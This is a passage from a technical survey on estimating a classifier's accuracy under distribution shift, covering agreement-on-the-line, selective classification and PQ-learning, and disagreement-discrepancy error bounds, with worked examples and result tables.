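Disagreement depends on the inputs and the models, not on the correct labels, so a pure concept shift doesn't change it. Suppose two spam filters each classify 95% of a user's email correctly and agree on 94%. Both mark newsletters, which make up 10% of her email, as spam, and this is correct until she starts to want them. Each filter's accuracy then falls to 85%, but they still agree on 94%. ALine would detect no change, even with a better fit or more filters.

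When the inputs and the labelling rule both change, agreement responds only to the change in the inputs. Lee and colleagues fitted random-features models to 1,000 images at a time from CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet) and Camelyon17, and tested them on corrupted images or on tissue samples from another hospital. Shared-sample disagreement followed a line on all three datasets, but error showed no clear line on Tiny ImageNet or Camelyon17. The researchers attribute this mismatch to the labelling rule changing along with the inputs.

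The 2025 theory is meant to rule out cases like this, where disagreement follows a clean line but error does not, although this case involved regression models and squared error. Concept shift may not be the cause, because fog does not change what a picture shows, and moving to another hospital does not change what counts as a tumour.

### Fine-tuned models that start too close together

Classifiers now usually start from a pretrained model, and copies of one pretrained model can easily be too similar. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* compared three ways of making the copies differ: starting them with different random weights in the final layer, showing them the training examples in different orders, and training them on different random subsets of the data.

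Only the random final layer reliably gave an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. When the models differed in the order or subsets of their training data, the agreement line ran closer to the diagonal, as expected from the similarity argument. The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score. SQuAD-Shifts tests how well models answer questions about passages from new kinds of text, here Amazon reviews and Reddit posts. SNLI is a sentence-pair dataset with the same labels as MNLI.

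| What differs between copies | CIFAR-10, corrupted | SQuAD-Shifts, Amazon | SQuAD-Shifts, Reddit | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer's starting weights | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of examples | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Subset of the data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

The choice of which source of variation to use mattered most for the image classifiers, which trained only a final layer on fixed features. It mattered less for the language models, because they updated all their weights and drifted further apart. For networks trained from scratch, any one of the three sources was enough.

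In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, disagreement matched error most closely when the models were trained on separate data, so a developer who followed those results could easily pick the wrong method here. The results may differ because Jiang and colleagues trained from scratch and looked mainly at familiar data. The follow-up suggests that random starting weights matter more for getting the right amount of agreement on new data.

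Using several pretrained models also gives variety. Fine-tuned versions of eleven language models, from small OPT and GPT-2 models to Llama 2 and two models derived from it, fell on a single accuracy line, and their agreement fell on a matching line. Vision models pretrained on different image collections often do not share a line, as *LCA-on-the-Line* also found.

The linearity check was useful in this study when the final layers started from random weights. The follow-up set aside twelve shifts where the R² for agreement was below 0.95, and ALine-D did badly on most of them. On ImageNet pictures with Gaussian noise (R² = 0.89), its error was 50%, against 13% for the confidence-threshold method ATC. As the previous section noted, the check does not detect this kind of failure when copies differ only in the order of their examples, so a developer has to prevent it before training by randomising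 the final layer.

### What test-time adaptation repairs

Even networks trained from scratch can depart from the accuracy line under Gaussian noise. CIFAR-10 images vary more in some directions than in others, while the noise adds the same variation in every direction. The noise therefore changes the shape of the image distribution as well as its scale, and a change in shape can move classifiers off the line.

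Kim and colleagues found that test-time adaptation to the unlabelled new data largely undoes the change of shape. One method they tested recomputes the averages and variances that the network's normalisation layers stored during training. Another, TENT, also updates those layers' parameters to make the predictions more certain.

Before adaptation, the features reaching the final layer for clean and noisy images had a cosine similarity of 0.69 between their class averages and 0.75 between their covariances, where 1 means that only the scale differs. After adaptation with TENT, these similarities rose to 0.99 and 0.97. If the remaining difference is treated as one of scale alone, the theory for linear classifiers predicts a line with a slope of about 0.75. The measured slope was 0.78.

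Adaptation can make the loss of accuracy predictable even where it does not remove it. On ImageNet pictures with shot noise, the adapted networks were still about 40 points less accurate than on clean pictures, but they lay close to a straight line.

The benefit of test-time adaptation depends on the shift and on what the method adjusts. TENT cut ALine-D's error from 5.9 to 0.8 points averaged over the CIFAR-10 corruptions, and from 13.5 to 2.3 on Camelyon17. The error fell only from 6.0 to 4.6 on corrupted ImageNet and hardly changed on iWildCam. A method that adjusts only the final classifier left the R² for agreement at 0.46 on Gaussian noise, probably because the features stayed misaligned. None of these methods uses labels from the new data, so they cannot correct a concept shift.

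### When better accuracy on familiar data means worse accuracy on new data

An accuracy line normally slopes upwards, so developers can pick the model with the best ID accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real cases where it slopes downwards. They took ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17 and retrained the final layer of each with ten seeds for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same network, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy in nearly all cases.

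The range of ID accuracies was narrow, so they also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. The downward slope was then obvious, and it often followed an upward one, as if OOD accuracy peaked and then fell while the classifiers kept adapting to the training hospitals. They found inverse correlations of varying strength on four of five other datasets.

Wenzel and colleagues' much larger study had reported no such trade-off, but Teney and colleagues think it sampled too narrow a range of models. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the downward slopes disappeared and the points formed the vertical band that Wenzel and colleagues had seen. An analyst who plots only finished models could therefore miss the trade-off.

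Agreement can stop tracking accuracy when models rely on a shortcut that misleads on the new data, as when two kinds of object swap backgrounds. Suppose that in a two-label task, the background gives the right label for 95% of familiar images and 30% of new ones, while the object's shape gives it for 85% of both. Two classifiers that follow the background agree on every image, so their agreement stays the same when their accuracy falls from 95% to 30%.

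If we add a classifier that relies on shape, and the two cues err independently, its agreement with either of the others falls from 81.5% to 36% on the new images. That drop would reveal the shift. But the agreement points still slope upwards while the accuracy points slope downwards, so someone using the agreement line would choose the classifiers that rely on the background, which are 30% accurate on the new images, over the shape classifier, which is 85% accurate.

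On Camelyon17, the agreement check indicated a problem with standard neural networks. The R² for agreement was 0.23 in the original agreement-on-the-line study and 0.59 for the CLIP-based classifiers. A low R² is a reason not to trust ID accuracy as a guide to OOD accuracy, but it does not show that the relation between them has reversed.

Noisy labels may be another cause of the same problem. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) names noisy data as a pitfall for generalisation to new distributions. A model that fits mislabelled examples exactly has to use incidental features of those examples, which could mislead it if they become more prominent in new data. Agreement might not reveal this if the models were trained on the same wrong labels, because they could all learn the same false cues. Models trained on separate samples would have fitted different mistakes and should disagree more.

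Benchmarks on which agreement works well may not test whether models rely on shortcuts. If the new data reversed a shortcut, the models that relied on it most would do best on familiar data and worst on new data, producing a downward slope. A benchmark on which the best ID model is also the best OOD model is therefore unlikely to contain a strong reversal of this kind, though it may still be a fair test of changes such as fog or new cameras.

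ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours, does test it. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports results for two versions in which colour is linked to the label with a strength of 90% and 80%, and a third in which the 90% link is reversed. Standard methods kept high accuracy on the first two versions and did poorly on the third. Adding a version with a 70% link in the usual direction helped little, but adding one with an 80% link in the reversed direction brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical one.

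Measuring agreement would probably not have revealed the failure of classifiers that all follow colour, since colour would mislead them all in the same way. ALine's results on shifts with a clean agreement line are good evidence about shifts that preserve the ranking of models, but weak evidence about shifts that overturn it.

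## Agreement across every model that fits the data

When a few trained networks all use the same shortcut, they agree because the training method favours it. Other models may fit the data equally well and give different answers. Agreement among all the models that fit the data is much stronger evidence, because if one of those models is exactly right, the answer they share must be correct.

### The version space and the region of disagreement

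The argument starts from a fixed set of candidate models, called the model class, such as all straight-line boundaries or all settings of one network's weights. The version space is the set of candidates that label every training example correctly. The region of disagreement contains the inputs on which at least two of these models give different labels. On all other inputs, they all agree.

Suppose that in a painkiller trial, no tested dose up to 2 mg brings relief and every tested dose from 5 to 8 mg does. Let the class contain every rule of the form "doses above a certain cutoff bring relief". The rules that fit the trial have cutoffs between 2 and 5 mg, so they disagree only about doses in that range.

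A training method that puts the cutoff midway between the two groups will always set it at about 3.5 mg, so ten runs would all predict no relief at 3 mg. But a cutoff of 2.5 mg fits the trial data just as well and predicts relief at 3 mg.

Unanimity also depends on the class of models. Suppose we add windows, which are rules that predict relief only for doses between a lower and an upper limit. All the cutoff rules predict relief at 9 mg, but a window from 4 to 8.5 mg also fits the trial and predicts no relief at that dose.

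| Dose | Repeated runs of the midpoint method | All cutoffs that fit | All cutoffs and windows that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mg | No relief | No relief | No relief |
| 3 mg | No relief | Disagree | Disagree |
| 6 mg | Relief | Relief | Relief |
| 9 mg | Relief | Relief | Disagree |

### Why unanimous answers are never wrong

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, built a classifier that labels a new input only when every model in the version space gives it the same label, and otherwise abstains.

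The guarantee holds if the training labels contain no mistakes and the true rule, which determines the correct labels, belongs to the class. The true rule then labels every training example correctly, so it is in the version space. Wherever the version space is unanimous, its members agree with the true rule, so the classifier never gives a wrong answer.

This proof doesn't depend on where the new inputs come from, so it holds under any covariate shift. It fails under concept shift, because the true rule changes.

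El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that no other method with this certainty can label a larger share of inputs. If a method labels an input in the region of disagreement, some rule that fits the data gives that input the other label, and that rule could be the true one.

### How often the classifier must abstain

For a class of N rules and m training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier abstains on at most

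(N × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

of the inputs from the training distribution. With 1,000 rules, 100,000 examples and δ = 5%, that is 0.7%. With a million rules the formula gives more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing. By comparison, the standard error bound for a classifier that always answers grows only with the logarithm of N, and a million rules would still give an error of at most 0.02%. The abstention bound is close to the best possible, because for some classes the classifier really does have to abstain about that often.

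With infinitely many rules, the classifier may have to abstain on every new input. Suppose no dose in the trial brought relief and the class of rules contains all windows. Any untested dose could lie in a narrow window between two tested ones, so the rules in the version space agree only on the tested doses. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved a similar result for linear classifiers. If the two classes of data lie on arcs that bulge towards each other, the classifier abstains on every new input, however large the training set.

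The results are better for less contrived data. If the inputs come from a mixture of normal distributions, the abstention rate of linear classifiers shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. Checking unanimity is also easy for linear classifiers. We add the new input to the training set with each label in turn and test whether a flat boundary can still separate the classes. If it can for both labels, the classifier abstains.

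The disagreement coefficient measures how favourable a problem is in this respect. Hanneke (2007) introduced it in *A Bound on the Label Complexity of Agnostic Active Learning*, a study of learners that choose which examples to have labelled. It is calculated from all the rules that differ from the true rule on at most a share r of inputs. The share of inputs on which at least two of these rules disagree is divided by r, and the coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all r. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes it informally as the rate at which the region of disagreement collapses.

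If doses are spread evenly from 0 to 10 mg and the true cutoff is 4 mg, a cutoff that is wrong on at most 5% of doses lies between 3.5 and 4.5 mg. These cutoffs disagree only on doses in that range, which are 10% of all doses, so the coefficient is 2. Once every rule in the version space is within 1% of the truth, the classifier abstains on at most 2% of inputs. If instead no dose works and the class contains all windows, a window covering 5% of doses is within 5% of the truth wherever it lies. The rules within 5% of the truth then disagree on every dose, which gives a ratio of 20. At 1% the ratio is 100, and it grows without limit as the percentage shrinks.

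*The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) proves conversely that if abstention falls roughly in proportion to 1/m, the coefficient can grow only slowly as r shrinks.

These limits on abstention apply only to inputs from the training distribution. If a new clinic prescribes only doses above 8 mg, a classifier that considers windows abstains on every patient. It makes no mistakes there, and its abstentions reveal the shift, but it doesn't help anyone choose a dose.

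### PQ-learning: a guarantee for any new distribution

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, accept a few errors in exchange for answering more often. Their framework is called PQ-learning. A learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution P and unlabelled examples from a new distribution Q, which may be anything. It returns a classifier and the set of inputs on which the classifier will answer. With high probability, the learner must achieve

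share of Q answered wrongly + share of P on which it abstains ≤ ε.

The abstention limit applies to P because Q might contain only inputs unlike any in training, so no method can guarantee answers on most of Q. Where the two distributions overlap, the limit on P also bounds abstentions on Q. If the classifier abstains on 1% of P, then its abstentions on inputs at most three times as common in Q as in P make up at most 3% of Q.

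Their algorithm, Rejectron, handles two-label tasks as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a rule that agrees with h on every training example and disagrees with it on as many of the new inputs as possible.
3. Abstain from now on wherever that rule and h differ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the remaining inputs until no such rule disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the new inputs.

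The true rule is a candidate in step 2 because it agrees with h on the training examples. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the new inputs that it still answers, the search could pick the true rule and continue. So when the search stops, the error on those inputs is at most ε. Each round removes more than a share ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never abstains on a training example. Because the set of inputs it answers is defined by so few rules and contains every training example, that set will rarely exclude other inputs from P.

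In the trial where no dose worked, an effective window cannot contain a tested dose, so it must lie inside a single gap between tested doses. A PQ-learner therefore needs to abstain only in gaps where many new patients' doses fall, and it can predict no relief everywhere else. If the window lies in a gap where the learner still answers, few new patients get a wrong prediction, because few of their doses fall in that gap.

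The guarantee needs much more data than ordinary learning. For windows with 100,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled examples, the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues gives, with 95% probability, an error of at most 8.9% on Q and an abstention rate of at most 4.5% on P. A standard bound for new data from P, with no abstention, gives an error of at most 0.06%. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that for some classes no method can do much better than their theorem guarantees. Halving ε takes about four times as many examples under an arbitrary shift, but about twice as many without one.

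The paper includes a small experiment on handwritten letters, using a simplified method that trains a model to tell old inputs from new ones and abstains on those that look new. The training data contained eight lowercase letters, and half of the new data were either capitals or adversarial images. The adversarial images were 3,000 copies of a letter that the classifier misread, each with a single pixel slightly changed. The method kept both error and abstention low. SelectiveNet, an earlier classifier that can abstain, coped well with the capitals but got the adversarial images wrong, because it decides when to abstain without seeing the new data. The experiment supports the use of unlabelled data but does not test the search for disagreeing rules, which the simplified method leaves out.

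### Asking a human when probable models differ

A system that acts in the world can hand over to a person instead of abstaining. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a system that learns to imitate a human demonstrator and asks her to act when its models of her differ. It works as follows:

1. Give every candidate model of the demonstrator a starting weight, and update the weights by Bayes' rule each time she acts.
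2. Rank the models by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
3. Take each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
4. Use the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the system imitates a doctor and keeps two models. One predicts that she prescribes drug A 90% of the time and drug B 10% of the time, and the other predicts 60% and 40%. The system prescribes each drug with the lower of the two predicted probabilities, which is 60% for A and 10% for B, and asks her in the remaining 30% of cases. If both models predict 50% for each drug, it never asks, because the models agree, even though her choices are random.

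If the true model is among those kept, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to choose a given action itself, so it never takes an action that she would never take. Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability that the true model is always kept is at least 1 − α/w, where w is the model's starting weight. They also proved that events that would be extremely unlikely if the demonstrator acted alone remain unlikely when the imitator acts.

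In a toy example, the imitator recommended restaurants to three clients who would leave if the suggestions didn't match their tastes. It had about half a million candidate models. Each of the 20 runs lasted 32,768 time steps, and about 12,300 of those steps required a recommendation. The imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4% of its recommendations, and no client left.

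The proven guarantee is far weaker, limiting only the sum, over all time steps, of the cubed probability of asking a question. In this example, with equal starting weights, the limit is about 10⁵⁰. Because the limit is finite, questions eventually become rare, but it is too large to give a useful estimate of when.

### When no candidate is right

All these guarantees depend on the true rule being in the class. If the painkiller stops working above 8.5 mg but the class contains only cutoffs, every rule that fits the trial wrongly predicts relief at 9 mg. Likewise, if the imitator's most probable models share a mistake, it makes that mistake without asking for help. Cohen and colleagues name this as a main weakness of their results, since a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly.

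A weaker assumption is that some candidate is nearly right, with an error rate of at most η on both the old distribution P and the new distribution Q. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the guarantee is then considerably worse, because no method can guarantee that both its error on Q and its abstention rate on P will be below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%.

A newer PQ-learner, in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), shows where the assumption enters. The share of new inputs that its classifier answers wrongly is at most

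λ_test + R × (λ_train + training error of the classifier) + ε.

Here λ_train and λ_test are one candidate's error rates on the old and new data, and R is a parameter greater than 1. If the candidate errs on 1% of old data and 2% of new data, the classifier errs on 1% of old data, and R is 10, then the bound is 22% plus ε. Measuring λ_test requires labels from the new distribution. If every candidate relies on the same shortcut, λ_test is large for all of them, and the bound allows a large error.

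Wrong labels in the training data exclude the true rule from the version space. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the true rule scores about 98% on the training set, while a network that memorises the set scores 100% and stays in the version space. Researchers can instead use the Rashomon set, which contains all the models in the class whose accuracy is close to the best achievable. If accuracy is measured on held-out data, where memorising doesn't help, this set should include the true rule as long as the class does.

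*Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) drops the requirement that some candidate be exactly right. It shows that, under a technical condition on the class of candidates and the data, a classifier that can abstain can match the best candidate's performance on the inputs it answers. The classifier abstains less as the amount of data grows, at a rate that depends on the disagreement coefficient. This guarantee is weaker because the best candidate on familiar data may rely on a shortcut.

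### What remains for neural networks

A class of large neural networks probably contains a good approximation of the true rule, but it also contains too many other rules. A network that can memorise its training set can usually memorise one more example with either label. The region of disagreement then covers almost everything outside the training set, and the perfect classifier would almost never make a prediction.

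The Rashomon set excludes networks that do badly on held-out ID data, but the networks left in it can still give almost any answer on OOD inputs, because the held-out data contain none. To get unanimity on such inputs, a developer has to narrow the class further, for example to the networks that standard training tends to produce, and the narrower class may not contain the true rule. This seems to have happened with the BERT copies and the passive sentences in HANS. A model that understands the passive would presumably do as well on MNLI and so belong to the Rashomon set, but none of the 100 runs produced one.

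Rejectron's search for a disagreeing rule is also impractical for neural networks in its original form. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, point out that it handles only two labels, has no safeguard against overfitting and needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the training set's size. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that would be about 2.5 billion examples. Rejectron also assumes a procedure that always finds the candidate with the lowest error, which training a neural network does not guarantee.

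Practical versions train a critic, as in Rosenfeld and Garg's method. If the critic fits the familiar data as well as the original network but labels a new input differently, the models in the class do not all agree on that input. Training may fail to find such a critic even when one exists, because it searches only a small part of the class.

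## Bounding error by training a model to disagree

An auditor can search for the model that disagrees most with the deployed classifier on new data while matching it on familiar data, rather than sample networks and hope they differ. If even that model rarely disagrees with the classifier, the classifier is probably accurate on the new data. Searching every rule that fits the training data, as in the previous section, is impractical for neural networks, so researchers instead train a critic to disagree and rely on an assumption.

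### Why the classical bounds are usually vacuous

The classical version of this search is a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues from 2010, which Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, take as their starting point. For every classifier in a class,

error on new data ≤ error on familiar data + divergence + λ.

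The divergence (in full, the HΔH-divergence) is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on familiar data and how often they disagree on new data. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on familiar and new data that any single model in the class achieves.

The proof compares the classifier with the model that achieves λ. On familiar data, the rate at which the two disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. On new data, it can exceed that sum by at most the divergence. Adding the second model's error rate on new data gives the bound.

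The bound is usually vacuous: it is 100% or more, so it rules nothing out. In the painkiller trial from the previous section, every cutoff between 2 and 5 mg fits the data. Suppose new patients take doses from 3 to 4 mg. The rules with cutoffs at 2.5 and 4.5 mg agree on every tested dose but disagree on every new patient, so the divergence is 100%.

Yet the classifier in use has its cutoff at 3.5 mg, and no other cutoff disagrees with it on more than half of the new patients. The divergence is 100% only because of a pair that doesn't include this classifier. Rosenfeld and Garg make the same point about linear classifiers, noting that an auditor wants to bound the error of one classifier, not of every classifier in the class. They add that searching over all pairs is often intractable. The term λ also can't be measured without labels for the new data.

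### Comparing a classifier with check models

Chuang and colleagues keep the deployed classifier fixed and search only for its partner, within a chosen set of check models. They define the proxy risk as the highest rate at which any check model disagrees with the classifier on the new data. Two models' error rates cannot differ by more than their disagreement rate, so

error on new data ≤ proxy risk + error of the best check model on new data.

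If the proxy risk is 20% and the best check model errs on 10% of new inputs, the classifier errs on at most 30% of them. The auditor can measure the proxy risk but not the check model's error. The proxy risk differs from the classifier's error by at most the worst check model's error on new inputs. The set of check models should therefore include at least one that is accurate on new inputs and exclude any that are inaccurate.

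Chuang and colleagues use networks trained for domain adaptation as check models. An encoder turns familiar and new inputs into features, and a classifier predicts labels from the features. Training minimises the error on familiar data plus a penalty for differences between the two feature distributions. The check models are the networks that do well on this combined objective.

The encoder must not be too flexible. In a toy example, a nonlinear encoder meets the training objective perfectly while mapping each class of new points onto the opposite class of familiar points, so every new label is wrong. When the researchers moved from plain handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds, adding encoder layers beyond the best depth raised the error by up to 19.8%. They use the proxy risk to choose the encoder's complexity.

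Rosenfeld and Garg object that this method only estimates error, because nobody can compute the bound, and that its many settings make it hard to tune and to scale to modern networks. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) avoid the unknown term by measuring the classifier's disagreement, on unlabelled data, with a second model whose error they can certify. But such certificates normally apply to data from the training distribution, so they would not certify the second model's error after a shift.

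### The disagreement discrepancy

Rosenfeld and Garg don't need a partner that is accurate on new data. For a classifier h and another model h′, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

Δ(h, h′) = disagreement on new data − disagreement on familiar data.

It is negative if the two models disagree more on familiar data. A classifier's error is its rate of disagreement with the true labelling y*, so it follows from the definition that

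error on new data = error on familiar data + Δ(h, y*).

This identity assumes that the same rule labels both sets of data, which excludes concept shift.

Nobody can measure Δ(h, y*) without labels for the new data, so Rosenfeld and Garg replace y* with a critic, trained to make the discrepancy as large as possible. They assume that

Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, critic).

They argue that the critic is chosen to differ from h on the new data, while the true rule is not chosen that way. They note that if the true rule were the worst possible one for h, h would be exactly 0% accurate after the shift.

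The assumption must hold if the critic's class contains the true rule and the search is perfect. In the painkiller example, the best critic disagrees with the 3.5 mg cutoff on half of the new patients and on none of the tested doses, so the bound is 50%. Rosenfeld and Garg have to make the assumption for neural networks because their critics are linear and may not include the true rule. They still expect some linear critic to differ from h at least as much as the true rule does, citing evidence that simple functions of a trained network's features can stay accurate under a shift.

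### The bound and its proof

With the assumption, the error on new data is at most the error on familiar data, minus the disagreement with the critic on familiar data, plus the disagreement on new data. An auditor can measure all three on n_S labelled familiar examples and n_T unlabelled new ones that were not used in training. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ measured familiar error + measured Δ(h, critic) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) × ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_S × n_T)].

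The last term allows for sampling error, and its derivation is short:

1. A familiar example adds 1/n_S to the measured total if both models give it the same wrong label. It subtracts 1/n_S if h is right and the critic differs. Otherwise it adds nothing. Its contribution can therefore vary by 2/n_S.
2. A new example adds 1/n_T if the models differ and nothing otherwise, so its contribution can vary by 1/n_T.
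3. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent, bounded terms is likely to be from its expected value. Here, the true total exceeds the measured one by t or more with probability at most exp[−2t² / (4/n_S + 1/n_T)].
4. Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for t gives the last term.

Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of familiar data, and its critic disagrees with it on 3% of familiar data and 25% of new data, a discrepancy of 22 points. With 5,000 examples of each kind and 99% confidence, the sampling term is 4.8 points, so the error on new data is at most 5 + 22 + 4.8, or about 32%. With only 68 new examples, as in some of Rosenfeld and Garg's test sets, the sampling term would be at least 18 points.

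Apart from sampling error, the assumption and the bound are equivalent, so labels collected later can confirm the assumption. In the example, a measured error below about 21% on 5,000 labelled new examples would confirm it with 99% confidence. Rosenfeld and Garg ran this test on shifts with at least 500 new examples, accepting a one-in-a-million chance of a false confirmation. The test confirmed the assumption on 56% of these shifts when the critic used the network's features, and on 26% when it used the network's output scores. The test was inconclusive on the other shifts.

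### What the critic can see

Rosenfeld and Garg freeze the classifier and train only a linear layer, the critic, on top of it. The critic takes either the network's internal features or its output scores, one per label. Output scores contain less information, so a critic trained on them disagrees less with the classifier. This gives tighter bounds but makes it easier to miss a real failure.

In the earlier example of a shortcut, a classifier that follows the background mislabels 5% of familiar images and 70% of new ones, while shape gives the right label for 85% of images in both groups. If the features also encode shape, a critic that follows shape disagrees with the classifier on 18.5% of familiar images and 64% of new ones, which gives a bound of 50.5% before the sampling term. This is a clear warning, but it is lower than the true error of 70% because shape is an imperfect guide to the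 label and no critic limited to these two cues can do better. If the output scores reflect only the background, a critic trained on them finds no discrepancy, and the bound stays at 5%.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the effect of removing information by keeping only the directions in which the features varied most. As they removed more directions, the bounds became tighter, and then many of them failed. Critics with too little information took longer to reach agreement with the classifier on familiar data, which gave some warning of the problem. The researchers turned this delay into a score that needs no labels and roughly tracks how tight the bound is, though they call it far from perfect.

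### How the bound performed

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets covering everyday objects, satellite photographs and tumour detection. They trained models in the ordinary way and with four methods that also learn from unlabelled new data. Two of these, DANN and CDAN, are domain-adversarial, meaning they penalise features that reveal whether an input is familiar or new. The table compares the bound, at 99% confidence, with methods that estimate error from a single model's confidence. COT is closely related to COTT. An estimate counts as valid if it is at least as high as the true error.

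| Method | Average gap to true error, other training (points) | Valid, other training | Average gap to true error, domain-adversarial (points) | Valid, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 10.8 | 2% |
| DOC | 10.5 | 17% | 10.9 | 2% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 | 18% |
| COT | 6.9 | 26% | 8.1 | 18% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| Critic on output scores | 15.0 | 99% | 9.4 | 75% |
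| Critic on output scores, no sampling term | 8.3 | 76% | 6.4 | 42% |

An estimator that erred equally often in each direction would be valid about half the time. The confidence-based methods are valid much less often than that, so they usually overestimate a classifier's accuracy. When ATC overestimated accuracy, it was off by 8.4 points on average without domain-adversarial training, and the confidence-based methods tended to get worse as the true error rose. The critic on output scores was about twice as far from the true error as ATC, but it almost never underestimated it.

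An alternative is to add a safety margin to a confidence-based estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg chose margins using all but one dataset and tested them on the remaining one. With a margin meant to make 95% of its estimates valid, ATC produced valid estimates 94% of the time, and its average gap was 15 points, the same as the critic's. But when ATC underestimated the error, it was off by an average of 8.8 points, compared with 0.1 for the critic.

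The bound failed more often after domain-adversarial training, as Rosenfeld and Garg had reason to expect. Any critic with a large discrepancy can also tell familiar inputs from new ones by guessing "new" wherever it disagrees with the classifier. With equal numbers of both, its accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2, or 61% in the example above. Domain-adversarial training removes the features that make such guesses possible, so it reduces the discrepancy a critic can find without necessarily reducing the classifier's error. Where the bound failed, it was too low by 5.3 points on average, compared with about 10 points for ATC and COT.

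### When training misses the largest disagreement

If training misses the critic with the largest discrepancy, the bound may be too low. Disagreement counts change in jumps, so gradient descent cannot minimise them directly. Researchers therefore train the critic with a surrogate loss, a smooth function used in place of the count. On familiar data, they use cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, to reward agreement with h.

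For new data, Chuang and colleagues used the negative of cross-entropy. This loss can fall without limit on a single example, so a critic can score well by disagreeing extremely confidently on a few inputs and agreeing on the rest. Rosenfeld and Garg replaced it with

log[1 + exp(score of h's label − average score of the other labels)],

which found much larger discrepancies.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that this loss also misses disagreement when there are more than two labels. A loss that Ginsberg and colleagues use to detect harmful shifts has the same flaw. The flaw remains even with unlimited data and a critic that can compute any function.

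An ideal critic disagrees with h on every input that is more common in the new data than in the familiar data. With ten labels, the best critic under Rosenfeld and Garg's loss disagrees only on inputs that are at least 1.8 times as common in the new data. This threshold is the ratio of two forces on a critic that scores all ten labels equally: cross-entropy pulls it towards h's label with a strength of 0.9 per familiar example, and the disagreement loss pushes it away with a strength of 0.5 per new example. Under Ginsberg and colleagues' loss, the threshold is 9 times, because the loss favours spreading the probability not given to h's label evenly over the other nine labels, so each gets only a ninth of it.

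Suppose one group of images makes up 20% of the familiar data and 30% of the new data. A critic that disagreed on all of them would add 10 points to the discrepancy. But they are only 1.5 times as common in the new data, so with ten labels both losses are lower for a critic that agrees on them. The bound is then 10 points lower than if the critic had disagreed.

Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the critic's probability for h's label. Their proof that minimising this loss leads to the largest discrepancy appears to have a gap. For an input that is 1.5 times as common in the new data, the loss is lowest at p = 40%, no matter how the other 60% is divided. If three labels split 40/30/30, h's label is still the critic's top choice, so the critic agrees where it should disagree. One possible repair is to make the critic predict its most probable other label whenever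 p is below 50%. Even a complete proof would cover only unrestricted critics, not the linear ones used in practice.

The formula is also algebraically identical to an earlier loss that Rosenfeld and Garg had tested and credited to Pagliardini and colleagues. In their tests, this loss gave very large discrepancies on some shifts, but slightly smaller ones on average than their own loss.

Marchant and colleagues got the opposite result when they reran the experiments with Rosenfeld and Garg's code. Across 130 combinations of shift and model, the −log(1 − p) loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. The results may differ because they computed the losses on a logarithmic scale, which avoids rounding errors. On networks with domain-adversarial training, the number of failed bounds fell from 13 to 6. Bounds based on either loss still failed more often than they should have when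 the auditor asked for very high confidence. The −log(1 − p) loss also made a test for harmful shift more sensitive.

They then tried to break the bound by altering up to half of the new images. They changed each pixel by at most 4 of its 255 brightness levels, choosing changes that raised the classifier's true error while keeping the critic in agreement with it. The table shows some of the results.

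| Shift | Images altered | True error | Bound, Ginsberg and colleagues' loss | Bound, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss | Bound, −log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | None | 9.3% | 14.9% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Half | 35.7% | 15.4% | 20.2% | 28.5% |
| CIFAR-10 Frost | None | 16.9% | 16.9% | 26.5% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-10 Frost | Half | 35.7% | 14.5% | 27.0% | 51.9% |
| Satellite images, 2016–18 | None | 47.1% | 55.3% | 74.5% | 95.3% |
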